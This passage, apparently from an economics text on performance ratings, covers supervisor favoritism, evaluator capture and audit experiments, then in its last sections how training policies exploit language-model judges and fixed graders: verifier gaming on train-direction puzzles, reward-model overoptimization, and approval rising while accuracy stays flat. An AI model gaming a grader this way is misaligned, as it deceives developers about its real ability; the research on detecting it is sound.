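In Prendergast and Topel's 1996 model, a supervisor privately observes a worker's performance and reports it to the firm. She cares about her own pay and his, valuing each extra dollar he receives at η dollars. This number is positive if she likes him and negative if she dislikes him, and it averages zero across workers. She learns η after meeting him, and no one else knows it.

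The firm makes its own imperfect observation of the worker. It fines the supervisor λ/2 times the squared gap between her report and that observation, so λ acts as a price on favoritism. If each rating point earns the worker τ dollars, adding b points gives her satisfaction worth ητb and raises her expected fine by λb²/2. She does best to add

b = ητ/λ.

Suppose η is 0.1, λ is 1 and a rating point is worth $50. The supervisor adds 5 points to a friend's rating, which gives him $250 he did not earn. Doing so is worth $25 to her and costs her $12.50 in fines. If the firm doubles the value of a point to $100, she adds 10 points and the unearned pay quadruples to $1,000. A worker she dislikes as much as she likes her friend loses the same amounts. Stronger incentives for workers therefore make her ratings less accurate.

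Favoritism costs the firm money in two ways. Workers want higher wages if their pay depends on whether the boss likes them. The firm also uses ratings to decide which job suits each worker, so false ratings put people in the wrong jobs.

If these costs dominate, the firm should tie less pay to the supervisor's ratings and give more weight to information she cannot alter, even if it is less accurate. Prendergast and Topel call this bureaucracy. Once the ratings are in, the firm is knowingly ignoring useful information, but the supervisor would have distorted the ratings more if the firm had planned to use them fully.

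As examples, they cite a finding that only 14 percent of nonunion firms based layoffs on productivity alone, without regard to seniority. They also describe an economics department that grants tenure for six refereed articles, including one in a "top five" journal, and gives little weight to what senior colleagues think of the research.

These rules bring back older problems. Nobody can game seniority, but it does not reward effort. A publication count does, but a researcher can raise it by splitting one finding into several papers. An employer who adopts such a count to prevent favoritism may bring back the gaming that subjective evaluation was meant to prevent.

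Compression makes favoritism worse in this model. As in Rusinowska and Vergopoulos's model, the fine pulls the supervisor's ratings toward the average. If the fine halves the differences between ratings, the firm has to double the pay per point to preserve the incentive to work. Doubling the pay per point also doubles the bias, by the formula above.

### When favoritism pays for itself

In this model, supervisors value the power to help people they like and hurt people they dislike, and they will accept lower pay for a job that offers it. Favoritism can therefore benefit the firm. If the firm sets λ at the best level and false ratings do not lead to bad job assignments, this power is worth twice as much to the supervisor as the extra risk costs the worker. For example, if he needs another $500 a year to accept the risk, she will give up $1,000, including her expected fines. The firm gains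 $500 and sets his incentives as it would if she had no favorites.

If false ratings put people in the wrong jobs, the firm should penalize favoritism more heavily. Under the heavier penalty, however, a little more bias benefits the supervisor more than it harms everyone else, so the firm also ties more pay to her ratings.

The firm may be unable to set λ at the level that best controls favoritism. The fine depends partly on luck in what the firm observes, so a risk-averse supervisor may need a lower λ. The fine also motivates her to watch the work carefully, and the λ that produces the right amount of care may be wrong for controlling favoritism. In either case favoritism can become a net loss, and the firm does better with weaker incentives.

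The argument also assumes that workers know the risk of a hostile boss before they take the job and can hold out for higher wages. It counts a prejudiced supervisor's satisfaction at underpaying someone as a benefit, and without that benefit only the costs remain. Prendergast and Topel conclude from the argument that firms may seek out supervisors with strong likes and dislikes.

A predictable prejudice does not affect incentives in the model, because the firm can allow for it. The harm comes from uncertainty about how prejudiced a particular supervisor is. If favoritism is a net loss and this uncertainty is greater for women, firms should base women's pay more on objective measures. Prendergast and Topel cite evidence from Goldin that women work in occupations that rely more on such measures, though they may be in those occupations for other reasons.

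### Ratings in company records

The best-known figures on leniency and compression come from the personnel files of two large American manufacturers. Medoff and Abraham, in *Experience, Performance, and Earnings* (1980), studied 4,788 managers and professionals at Company A and 2,841 at Company B, all of them white men. At Company A, supervisors rated 74.3 percent "good" and 20.2 percent "outstanding," the top two of four categories. At Company B, they rated 36.6 percent "good" and 58.4 percent "superior." About 95 percent of the ratings at each company fell into two categories. Company B's scale had two categories for poor work, which supervisors never used.

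Baker, Jensen and Murphy (1988), in a passage quoted in the blog post *Lake Wobegon on the Job*, see these figures as a sign that managers avoid giving poor ratings. Company A's numbers are weak evidence of this, because its form told supervisors to set standards so that successful work would count as "good." Most of its managers may simply have done their jobs. Company B's numbers are stronger evidence. Its form defined "good" as performance that met expectations, yet supervisors rated 62 percent of the men above that level.

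Medoff and Abraham used the ratings only to rank people within a job grade, which is still possible when ratings are generous. They found that more experienced men in a grade earned more but did not get better ratings. This fits Prendergast and Topel's claim that firms rely on seniority when they could use ratings. But without a separate measure of performance, we can't tell from the files how far the ratings were from the truth.

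Moers's *Discretion and Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2005) compared subjective and objective measures within one firm, using records of the weight each had in employees' incentive contracts. Ratings on the subjective dimensions were closer to the median than ratings on the objective ones. Ratings were also higher and more compressed when supervisors used subjective measures, or several objective measures at once. Using several measures may have this effect because it lets the supervisor decide what counts. However, the comparison is weakened by the fact that the two kinds of measure cover different things. If employees differ more in sales than in cooperation, even an accurate supervisor will give them more similar ratings for cooperation.

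Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Social Ties and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, came closer to isolating the supervisor's bias, using data from a call center organization that included both supervisors' ratings and more objective measures of the same employees' work. Among employees with equal measured performance, those in smaller teams got better ratings. Weaker evidence suggested that supervisors also gave better ratings to employees they had rated before.

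Better information alone would not explain higher average ratings in small teams, because supervisors who notice more of the good work that the measures miss should notice more bad work too. If social ties explain the higher ratings, a supervisor can be lenient to her whole team without favoring anyone in it. This would still be unfair to members of large teams if the company paid bonuses from one pool, because they would get less for the same work.

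### A bonus makes supervisors generous

Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, tested a version of Prendergast and Topel's model in an online experiment. They had 780 workers type out text from 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. A different supervisor then rated each worker and was supposed to estimate the percentage of images typed correctly. The supervisor saw the worker's results on one or four of the ten pages and the distribution of scores for all workers.

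In some groups the researchers paid the worker 2 cents for every rating point. In some groups supervisors also lost money for inaccurate ratings. A 10-point error cost the supervisor only 4 cents, while 10 extra points earned the worker 20 cents. True performance averaged between 42 and 43 percent in every group.

| Bonus for the worker | Accuracy pay for the supervisor | Pages seen | Average rating | Variation in true performance that ratings predicted |
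|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 43.2 | 18% |
| Yes | No | 1 | 51.5 | 8% |
| No | Yes | 1 | 42.6 | 12% |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 46.7 | 13% |
| Yes | No | 4 | 50.4 | 17% |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 45.5 | 26% |

Without a bonus, supervisors showed no detectable leniency. Adding a bonus raised the average rating by 8 points, even though supervisor and worker were strangers who would never interact again. Paying for accurate ratings removed about two-thirds of the increase.

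The bonus also seems to have made the ratings less informative. Supervisors differed in their generosity, so an employer who saw only the ratings could not have known whether a high rating reflected good work or a generous supervisor. If every supervisor had added the same 8 points, the ratings would have predicted performance as well as before. With 130 pairs in each group, the estimated increase in the squared rating error is only marginally significant.

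Some compression is a sensible response to weak evidence. One page is a poor guide to performance on all ten, so a supervisor who sees a very bad page should give a rating closer to the average than that page suggests. In the groups with a bonus, supervisors who saw one page raised the rating by about 0.5 points for each extra percentage point of performance on it. Those who saw four pages raised it by about 0.7 points for each extra percentage point of average performance across them. An employer can therefore reduce this kind of compression by giving supervisors more information.

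Kusterer and Sliwka expected kinder supervisors to be more lenient, especially with a bonus at stake. They measured kindness by how each supervisor divided money with a worker other than the one they had rated. Kinder supervisors gave higher ratings when neither side had money at stake, but the bonus did not raise their ratings more than other supervisors'. Kinder supervisors also spent longer on the task and rated more accurately. The experiment could not test favoritism toward particular people because the workers were anonymous.

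### Raises for men and women in the Pakistani schools

*Understanding Gender Discrimination by Managers* (Brown, 2026) uses data on about 2,000 teachers in roughly 150 schools, from the Pakistani network where Brown and Andrabi compared judgment with a formula. Managers' ratings determined raises in some schools and served only as feedback in others, with schools assigned at random. Brown also randomly chose some teachers for more frequent classroom observation, and they received 50 percent more visits in the three months before the ratings.

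When ratings determined teachers' pay, women's raises were 20 to 24 percent lower than those of men of similar measured quality. There was almost no such gap in the raises that ratings would have earned where they were used only as feedback. In the schools where ratings determined pay, the gap was less than a third as large among teachers whom managers had to observe more often.

These gaps are measured in money, as the percentage raise multiplied by the teacher's salary. The effect of stakes on the gender gap in the percentage alone was not statistically significant. Brown concludes that managers favored better-paid men, not all men. A chance difference in men's salaries between the two groups of schools could also account for part of the gap. The estimate has also changed since an earlier version of *Understanding Gender Discrimination by Managers*, which covered 3,600 employees in 250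 schools and put the gap at 10 percent.

Other evidence from the same network suggests no bias. Andrabi and Brown found that teachers reported no more favoritism when managers' ratings set their raises. Teachers told Brown they saw no bias for or against women on average, whether or not money was at stake. Managers also rated imaginary teachers the same whether they had male or female names.

The findings are compatible. The ratings of imaginary teachers involved no money, and Brown found no gap in the real ratings either when no money was involved. Teachers may have missed a bias that did exist, because a woman who gets a 5 percent raise instead of 7 percent can't easily tell that her manager was unfair unless she knows her colleagues' raises and how well they taught.

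The managers may also have been favoring people with families to support. Brown tested this in 2023 by asking 239 public school principals to rank imaginary teachers. When the ranking affected pay, the principals scored both men and women 0.20 standard deviations higher if their spouse did not work. The spouse's job made no difference when pay was not affected. Among married teachers in Pakistan, 74 percent of women and 20 percent of men have a working spouse, so favoring single-earner households mostly benefits men. The principals did not expect men to complain or quit more often than women after a low raise. Brown had no data on spouses in the main experiment, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

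In Prendergast and Topel's formula, bias likewise vanishes when a rating has no effect on pay. In Brown's model, observation also helps by making favoritism easier to punish. When a manager knows little about a teacher's work, the employer can't easily distinguish favoritism from an honest mistake and so can't punish it severely. The manager can then give the benefit of the doubt to the people she wants to help.

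### The case for generous ratings

Employers may have good reasons to accept lenient ratings. A low rating can provoke retaliation, as it did among the workers in Sebald and Walzl's study, and an employer may prefer to overpay slightly to avoid this. Kusterer and Sliwka cite a laboratory experiment by Marchegiani and colleagues (2016) in which wrongly generous evaluations reduced workers' effort less than wrongly harsh ones. If supervisors can't avoid mistakes, this is a reason to err in the worker's favor.

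Praise may also make people work harder. *The Role of Performance Appraisals in Motivating Employees* (Kamphorst and Swank, 2012) models a worker who does not know how able he is and doubts whether his manager can recognize good work and reward it. Effort pays off more for able people. In the simplest case, the worker's effort equals his trust in the manager's judgment multiplied by the ability he believes he has.

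Suppose a worker's trust in his manager's judgment is 0.8 and he puts his ability at 1.5, so his effort, the product of the two, is 1.2. If praise raises his opinion of his ability to 1.8 and his trust is unchanged, his effort rises to 1.44. But if he suspects that he did badly, the praise may make him doubt her judgment. If his trust falls to 0.6, his effort is only 1.08, even with the higher opinion of his ability. If he knows that she praises everyone, he learns nothing from the praise and his effort stays at 1.2.

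The case for generous ratings is therefore strongest when the supervisor still distinguishes between better and worse performers. It is weaker when the employer needs the ratings to decide whom to promote. Prendergast and Topel quote an old rule of thumb that firms should separate appraisals from merit pay, and the results of Brown and of Kusterer and Sliwka support this as a way to get honest ratings. But a rating that does not affect pay gives a salesman no financial reason to stop gaming his commission.

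### Forced distributions and other remedies

Under a forced distribution, the employer fixes how many people can get each rating. If the employer in the example allows only two of the five employees a top rating, the lenient supervisor and the one who compresses her ratings both have to pick two people, and they correctly choose Dev and Eva. The supervisor with favorites chooses Ben and Eva. The quota has no effect on her favoritism, and because it limits the number of top ratings, giving one to Ben takes one away from Dev.

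Brown's schools had such quotas, yet the gender gap appeared anyway. Each favored man took a place that someone else could have had.

Quotas can also create errors. If all five members of a team deserve scores above 80, one still has to come last and may get a worse rating than a weaker employee in another team. Kusterer and Sliwka cite an experiment by Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013) in which a forced distribution raised performance among people who worked separately. When people depend on each other's help, quotas carry the same risk of sabotage as a fixed bonus pool.

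Paying supervisors for accurate ratings worked well for Kusterer and Sliwka because they knew exactly how many images each worker had typed correctly. Few employers can measure performance so exactly. Some companies instead have committees of supervisors review one another's ratings. Grabner, Kunneke and Moers, in *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias*, found that supervisors who inflated ratings got lower ratings themselves, while those who compressed ratings less were more likely to be promoted. Light oversight of supervisors also reduced favoritism in *Hierarchy and Performance Pay*, the experiment with Pakistan's agricultural advisers.

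Prendergast and Topel suggested in 1993 that firms make a supervisor responsible for the output of any job she fills by promotion. Berger, Herbertz and Sliwka (2011), in *Managerial Incentives and Favoritism in Promotion Decisions*, used a survey of about 36,000 employees at 305 German firms to examine whether managers' incentives were linked to fairer promotions. On average, 28 percent of full-time employees agreed that promotions went to those who best deserved them. Agreement was more common at firms that paid managers for performance or gave them a share of the gains. However, the firms had chosen their own pay plans, and those with incentive pay for managers may have been better run in other ways.

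## Evaluator capture and oversight of the evaluator

Evaluator capture occurs when an evaluator serves the interests of the people she evaluates instead of the organization's. Suppose a salesman meets his target by misleading customers, and his supervisor finds out. He would lose his bonus if she reported it, so he may reward her for keeping quiet, for example by covering for her mistakes or praising her when the company asks staff to rate their managers.

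A captured supervisor knows the truth about an employee's work and gains by hiding it. Influence, by contrast, can work on a loyal supervisor, who wants to rate people correctly but believes a flattering account of their work. Favoritism also differs from capture, because a supervisor can overrate a friend who gives her nothing in return. Better information helps a loyal supervisor rate people correctly, but a captured supervisor can hide that information too.

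Employees may trade high ratings without an explicit agreement. Leonelli (2025) studied an online retailer whose employees rate one another. Ratings were higher on average when two employees rated each other than when only one rated the other, and the difference was larger in lasting relationships. Employees who were similar or worked close together were also more likely to rate each other, so part of the difference may come from liking or familiarity rather than a trade.

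### Tirole's model of collusion

The standard model of capture comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), a working paper published as an article in 1986. It has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker knows whether conditions make his job easy, but the owner does not. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof, which she can hide but not forge.

Suppose a salesman gets $400 for reaching a monthly target. In one month out of four, his supervisor obtains proof that demand was so strong that he reached it without effort. The owner would then withhold the $400, and the salesman would stay in the job anyway. He is therefore willing to spend up to $400 to keep the proof hidden. He can't openly hand her cash, so each dollar he spends on favors is worth only 90 cents to her. To get the proof, the owner has to offer her at least 0.9 × 400 = $360. In general, the no-collusion condition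 is

s ≥ kΔ,

where s is the supervisor's reward for reporting, Δ is what the worker gains if she hides the proof, and k is the value to her of each dollar he spends.

Tirole's supervisor dislikes risk. If she did not, the owner could lower her salary by $90 a month, the average of her rewards, and honest reports would cost nothing extra. Because she does, the owner must pay her more on average to accept this irregular income, say $80 a month. The owner saves an average of $100 a month in bonuses, which leaves a net gain of $20 a month.

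The owner could instead withhold only $200 when the supervisor produces proof. The reward can then fall to $180. The cost of risk rises roughly with the square of the reward, so it drops to $20 a month. The owner saves $50 in bonuses and is left with $30. The owner therefore does better by relying less on the supervisor's reports, even though all of them are true.

The condition also limits how strong an incentive subjective evaluation can support. If the owner doubles the bonus, the salesman gains twice as much from the evaluator's silence, so the owner must also double the reward for reporting. Masking the evaluator's identity, as in the Chinese experiment, makes a deal harder because the worker does not know whom to bribe.

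A supervisor can also agree not to look for proof. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to workers who pay their supervisor to stop monitoring. Suppose the supervisor in the example spends effort worth $10 a month looking for proof. If she stops, she gives up an average of $90 a month in rewards, but she saves the $10 and the salesman can offer her favors worth $90 to her. To prevent this, the owner has to raise the reward from $360 to $400, because the supervisor collects it only one month in four. The increase would be smaller if looking took less effort or turned up proof more often. Bac and Kucuksenel similarly find that the owner can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost.

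### Paying for an opinion

Tirole's remedy works only if the supervisor has to prove that the month was easy. If the owner paid $360 for an unsupported opinion, the supervisor would call every month easy.

*Agency in Hierarchies* (Castro-Pires, 2023) analyzes a manager who rates a worker based on an impression that nobody else can check. The manager's pay cannot depend on the rating, because she would choose whichever rating paid her most. She isn't captured, and she benefits when the worker tries harder. But the owner pays the worker's wages, so she wants the worker to have the strongest possible incentive, whatever it costs the owner. She therefore gives only the ratings that pay the worker the most and the least, however many ratings the scale has, and the owner could do just as well with a two-rating scale.

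Castro-Pires notes that real ratings also tend to cluster at a few points, often only two. This supports the model only weakly, because leniency produces clusters as well. For example, the clusters that Medoff and Abraham found did not include the lowest rating.

An owner who wants honest opinions therefore has to compare them with something else, such as a second evaluation by someone with no stake in the first.

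### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform that included such second evaluations in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business.

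Under the rules, the regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

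- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

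Under the old system, auditors reported 7 percent of particulate readings as above the legal limit, compared with 59 percent in rechecks. They placed 73 percent of readings just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, while only 19 percent of rechecks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29 percent of readings.

The reform cut false passes by about 80 percent but did not end them. Auditors at the reformed plants still reported 39 percent of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the rechecks.

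Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants. The improvement therefore did not depend on attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. The difference came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above it. A few very dirty plants under the old system also enlarge the estimate, which fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings.

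The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, higher fixed pay from a central pool, and rechecks, because every reformed plant got all three. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe if nobody rechecked his work, and he would still want plants to think him lenient if he were not randomly assigned to them.

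Accuracy pay started a year later, which provides some separate evidence on its effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. But all these auditors got accuracy pay at the same time, so something else that changed for them that year could explain the jump.

The reform's measurements were also easier to check than most employers' evaluations, because a second team could measure the same chimney again. A supervisor's rating of a nurse can draw on a year of observation, which nobody can repeat.

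### Overseeing supervisors in Punjab

Agricultural advising is harder to recheck than pollution. *Hierarchy and Performance Pay* reports an experiment in 131 subdistricts of Punjab, Pakistan. Advisers visited farmers and held group trainings, which a supervisor in each subdistrict scheduled. A phone app recorded when and where the advisers worked.

The researchers randomly assigned subdistricts to one of three bonus plans or to a control group without bonuses. Under the first plan, the app's figures determined each adviser's monthly bonus. Under the second, the supervisor set the bonus and could consult the same figures. The third added light oversight to the second by sending senior officials a monthly report on the subdistrict, which also covered how well the supervisor kept up with tasks such as scheduling trainings.

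The table gives effects relative to the control group, taken from *Incentivizing Frontline Workers and their Supervisors*, an earlier draft by Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri (2024).

| Outcome | Formula | Supervisor | Supervisor with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer visits per month | +19 | +6 | +8 |
| Repeat visits to the same farmer, whole program | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Different villages visited per month | +2 | no clear effect | +2 |
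| Group trainings completed per month | no clear effect | no clear effect | nearly +2 |
| Length of group meetings (minutes) | +13 | +12 | +14 |
| Farmers' access to advice (standard deviations) | no clear effect | +0.06 | +0.06 |

The formula produced by far the most visits, but many were return trips to the same farmers. Advisers under the formula also visited more villages, mainly to see individual farmers. The last row comes from a phone survey of farmers the researchers picked from a provincial register, so advisers could not choose who answered. Access clearly improved only where supervisors decided the bonuses.

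Group meetings got 20 to 23 percent longer under all three plans. The formula did not reward length, so this counts against the usual worry that people paid by the visit will rush each one. But length is only a rough guide to quality, and farmers' knowledge did not detectably improve under any plan. The department had intended to update its advice but did not during the experiment.

There was also little sign of gaming. Only the number of farmers at each training clustered at the bonus thresholds, and it was the only figure that advisers reported entirely themselves. The app recorded times and locations automatically, and callers checked with farmers that visits had taken place. A formula based on such data may be harder to game than a sales commission.

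Supervisors without oversight gave larger bonuses to advisers of their own caste. Oversight made caste matter significantly less, and completed trainings and advisers' knowledge matter more. Supervisors with oversight looked at the performance summaries more often than those without it, but did not visit the field more often. About half said their superiors had followed up on a report.

Oversight did not make supervisors less generous. The average monthly bonus was 4,994 rupees with oversight and 4,845 without it, compared with 2,642 under the formula. Some of the gap between supervisors' bonuses and the formula's may reflect how high the department set the formula's thresholds, but leniency would also produce such a gap.

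The wider coverage came from the supervisors' own work. Supervisors under oversight assigned about 16 percent more trainings than those in the control group, and the advisers held more of them in different villages. The monthly report covered the scheduling of trainings, so supervisors may have been responding to a measure, much as advisers responded to the formula, though here the measure encouraged something useful. *Hierarchy and Performance Pay* also finds that oversight raised yields among marginalized farmers. The 2024 draft found no clear effect on average wheat yields, so the gain may not extend much beyond that group.

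### Calibration committees

Companies often oversee evaluators through a calibration committee, a group of managers who compare supervisors' ratings and can change them. Grabner and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which more than half of firms had one. Strategic Finance's *Employee appraisals and the calibration process* describes committees made up mostly of managers one level above the supervisors. The committees first agreed on what each rating meant, then reviewed everyone who shared a bonus pool.

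*The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems* (Demeré, Sedatole and Woods, 2019) used data from a large multinational. The company's calibration committees changed a quarter of the ratings, usually downward. They tended to lower ratings given by generous supervisors and raise those given by strict ones. This made supervisors more consistent and reduced leniency, but it also compressed the ratings further.

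The committees were less likely to change the rating of an employee far below them in the hierarchy. Demeré and coauthors interpret this as sensible deference to supervisors who know more. But it also means that a committee is least likely to correct a captured supervisor's ratings of the employees it knows least about.

In Emory Business' *Performance ratings* (2018), Sedatole said that supervisors' ratings moved closer to the committee's standards over time, but that the benefits were hard to weigh against the time and money the committees took. The ratings aren't necessarily more accurate as a result, because supervisors may just be learning what the committee wants to hear, like the analyst in Prendergast's model.

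Committees depend heavily on what supervisors tell them. Grabner and colleagues explain that a supervisor has to justify each rating and answer questions, and that the committee can compare her arguments with her colleagues', but that detecting bias remains difficult. They point out that good ratings for her staff can make a supervisor look like a good leader. She and her staff then both gain from inflated ratings, even without a bribe, much as the supervisor and worker in Tirole's model both gain when proof is hidden.

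In an online experiment, Patterson (2023) found that supervisors may rate more generously when they expect a committee of their peers to review the ratings. They may be trying to offset cuts they expect the committee to make.

According to *Why do performance evaluations become biased*, a summary on a researcher's website, committees generally change more ratings when they have more information about employees' performance, but this effect is weaker when the supervisor is influential. Committee members who are peers may also avoid challenging each other's ratings, since they can expect to be challenged in return. A committee, like a panel of language-model judges, is most useful when its members don't share the same errors or interests.

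### Does every overseer need another?

An overseer is also an evaluator and can be captured, lazy or corrupt. The regress objection is that each overseer therefore needs another, without end.

Another experiment in Punjab, with 600 procurement officers, shows that an overseer can make matters worse. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2020) reports that shifting authority from monitors to the officers they oversaw lowered the prices the government paid by 9 percent without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to hold up purchases until the end of the fiscal year. Performance pay for the officers made much difference only under monitors who did not cause such delays.

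One traditional answer is to end the chain of oversight with the owner, who bears the cost of bad evaluations. Castro-Pires traces this argument to Alchian and Demsetz (1972) but notes that they assumed performance could be verified. When it cannot be, an owner who does the rating is again tempted to renege, as in the model of Baker and colleagues.

Another answer is to make each round of checks much smaller than the one before. Suppose one overseer repeats a fifth of all evaluations, a second repeats a fifth of the first one's checks, and so on. The second overseer handles 4 percent of the original number and the third 0.8 percent. The checks never add up to more than 25 percent of the original number, however many overseers there are. This makes the regress manageable, but the checks work only if the overseers are independent of the people they check. The colleges that did the rechecks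 in Gujarat never audited plants of this type themselves, so the plants could not reward them with future business.

An overseer may need to check only a sample of an evaluator's reports if the evaluator files many and cannot tell which ones will be checked. If an auditor files ten false reports and each has an independent 20 percent chance of being checked, the chance that at least one is checked is 89 percent.

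The penalty also has to be large enough to deter false reports. Suppose a false report earns the auditor $100, the employer rechecks one report in five, and a recheck always exposes a false report. The auditor then has to lose more than $500 when caught. An employer who can impose only a $200 penalty would have to recheck more than half of the reports.

When nobody can repeat an evaluation, the employer can sometimes plant a case with a known answer. Castro-Pires describes a scheme by Rahman (2012) in which the employer randomly and secretly lets a worker shirk to see whether the monitor reports it. This gives the monitor a reason to watch closely all the time, even though the employer knows the truth only on the planted days.

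Sampling works worst for rare and important decisions. A supervisor may recommend someone for head nurse only once in several years. If the clinic reviewed one in five such recommendations, a captured supervisor would have an 80 percent chance of escaping review, and the clinic might have the wrong head nurse for a decade. The clinic would do better to have someone outside the ward review every candidate for head nurse, and to check only a sample of the routine ratings.

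## How models learn to exploit a language-model judge

A language-model judge that supplies the reward in training may score tens of thousands of answers from a single policy within hours, while a human supervisor may rate a few dozen people twice a year. If the judge tends to accept some kind of bad answer, the policy will probably produce that kind of answer many times, and each acceptance makes the policy more likely to produce it again.

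In one common training method, the policy writes several answers to the same problem and the judge scores each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a math problem and the judge accepts two, one correct and one that argues fluently for a wrong number. The second is a false positive, a bad answer that the judge accepts as good. Both earn the same reward, so training makes both kinds of answer more common. The policy can learn to produce false positives without intending to deceive or knowing that a judge exists, but training can only reinforce answers that the policy has produced.

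### Gaming a fixed grader

Fixed graders accept bad answers too. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles that describe several trains and the direction each one takes. Models had to find a general rule, such as that trains with a red car go east. The grader checked only whether the answer gave every listed train the right direction, so a model could pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one, without finding a rule.

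To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. They then trained two copies of a model, changing only the grader. With the original grader, the model's scores on the original and renamed puzzles diverged midway through training, and the gap kept widening. With a grader that used the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

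Models do not always exploit a loophole more as training continues. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write programs and graded the programs with about three tests per task. Nearly half of the programs that Zhang identified as falsely rewarded in the main experiment were definitely wrong. But false positives did not become more common over 400 training steps, and the models ended only 0.2 percentage points behind others trained with about a hundred tests per task. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the models already made without teaching them to make more.

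In the train puzzles, the bad answers satisfied a condition that a programmer had written, and a better condition fixed the problem. A language-model judge has no such written condition. It accepts a wrong answer because it resembles a good one in some way, and developers have to try wrong answers to find out which ones the judge accepts.

Developers still have good reasons to use judges. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that rule-based graders for mathematics almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14 percent of correct ones on average, often because the policy had written the answer in an unexpected form. When a small language model rechecked the answers the rules had rejected, the trained policy's best average score on math tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3 percent.

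### The rise and fall of true performance

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard evidence on what happens as training continues. The researchers studied reward models, which learn from many comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model, called the "gold" model, instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then used these smaller models to supply the reward.

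As a policy's score from a small reward model increased, its gold score first rose and then fell. This is a value curve with the amount of optimization on the horizontal axis rather than the size of a bonus.

The simplest version involves no training. The policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favorite. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in the gold score follows

gain = d(α − βd),

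where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the policy would normally write. Its square is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain then peaks at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers, and returns to zero at d = 4, the best of about 24 million. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets.

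Noise alone would not produce the fall in quality. Suppose the small model's score is the true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error both follow bell curves with the same variance. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of quality on average, so quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that something other than this kind of noise must contribute to the fall. One possibility is that the reward model consistently overrates a certain type of answer, which would be distortion.

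Gold scores were higher when the reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons. The larger of two policies did not overoptimize more than the smaller one. The gold scores came from a large model rather than a person, however, so the experiment shows how a small model's scores diverge from a large model's.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* how much the number of comparisons limits the gain. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may move from its starting point. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the limit set by the data by only about 41 percent. Moving the policy further than the data support brings no more gain and risks a decline.

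### Higher acceptance without higher accuracy

With a judge that only accepts or rejects, simple arithmetic shows how its approval can rise while the policy gets no better. If a is the policy's accuracy, t the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

acceptance rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f.

Suppose 30 percent of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the wrong ones. It accepts 48 percent overall. If training changes the wrong answers so that the judge accepts 90 percent of them too, the overall acceptance rate rises to 90 percent, although the policy still solves only 30 percent of the problems.

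Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses this formula to show that acceptance can exceed accuracy, *a*, by at most 1 − *a*, so the gap can be largest for the least accurate models. In the main experiment, a model answered grade-school math problems, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its own verdicts. Its acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 percent while its accuracy stayed near 20 percent. Accuracy was low because the required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy started at 84 percent, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only about 9 points after training.

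Zhou also repeated the training, rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, so training by itself did not cause the false approval.

### Wang's twelve pairings

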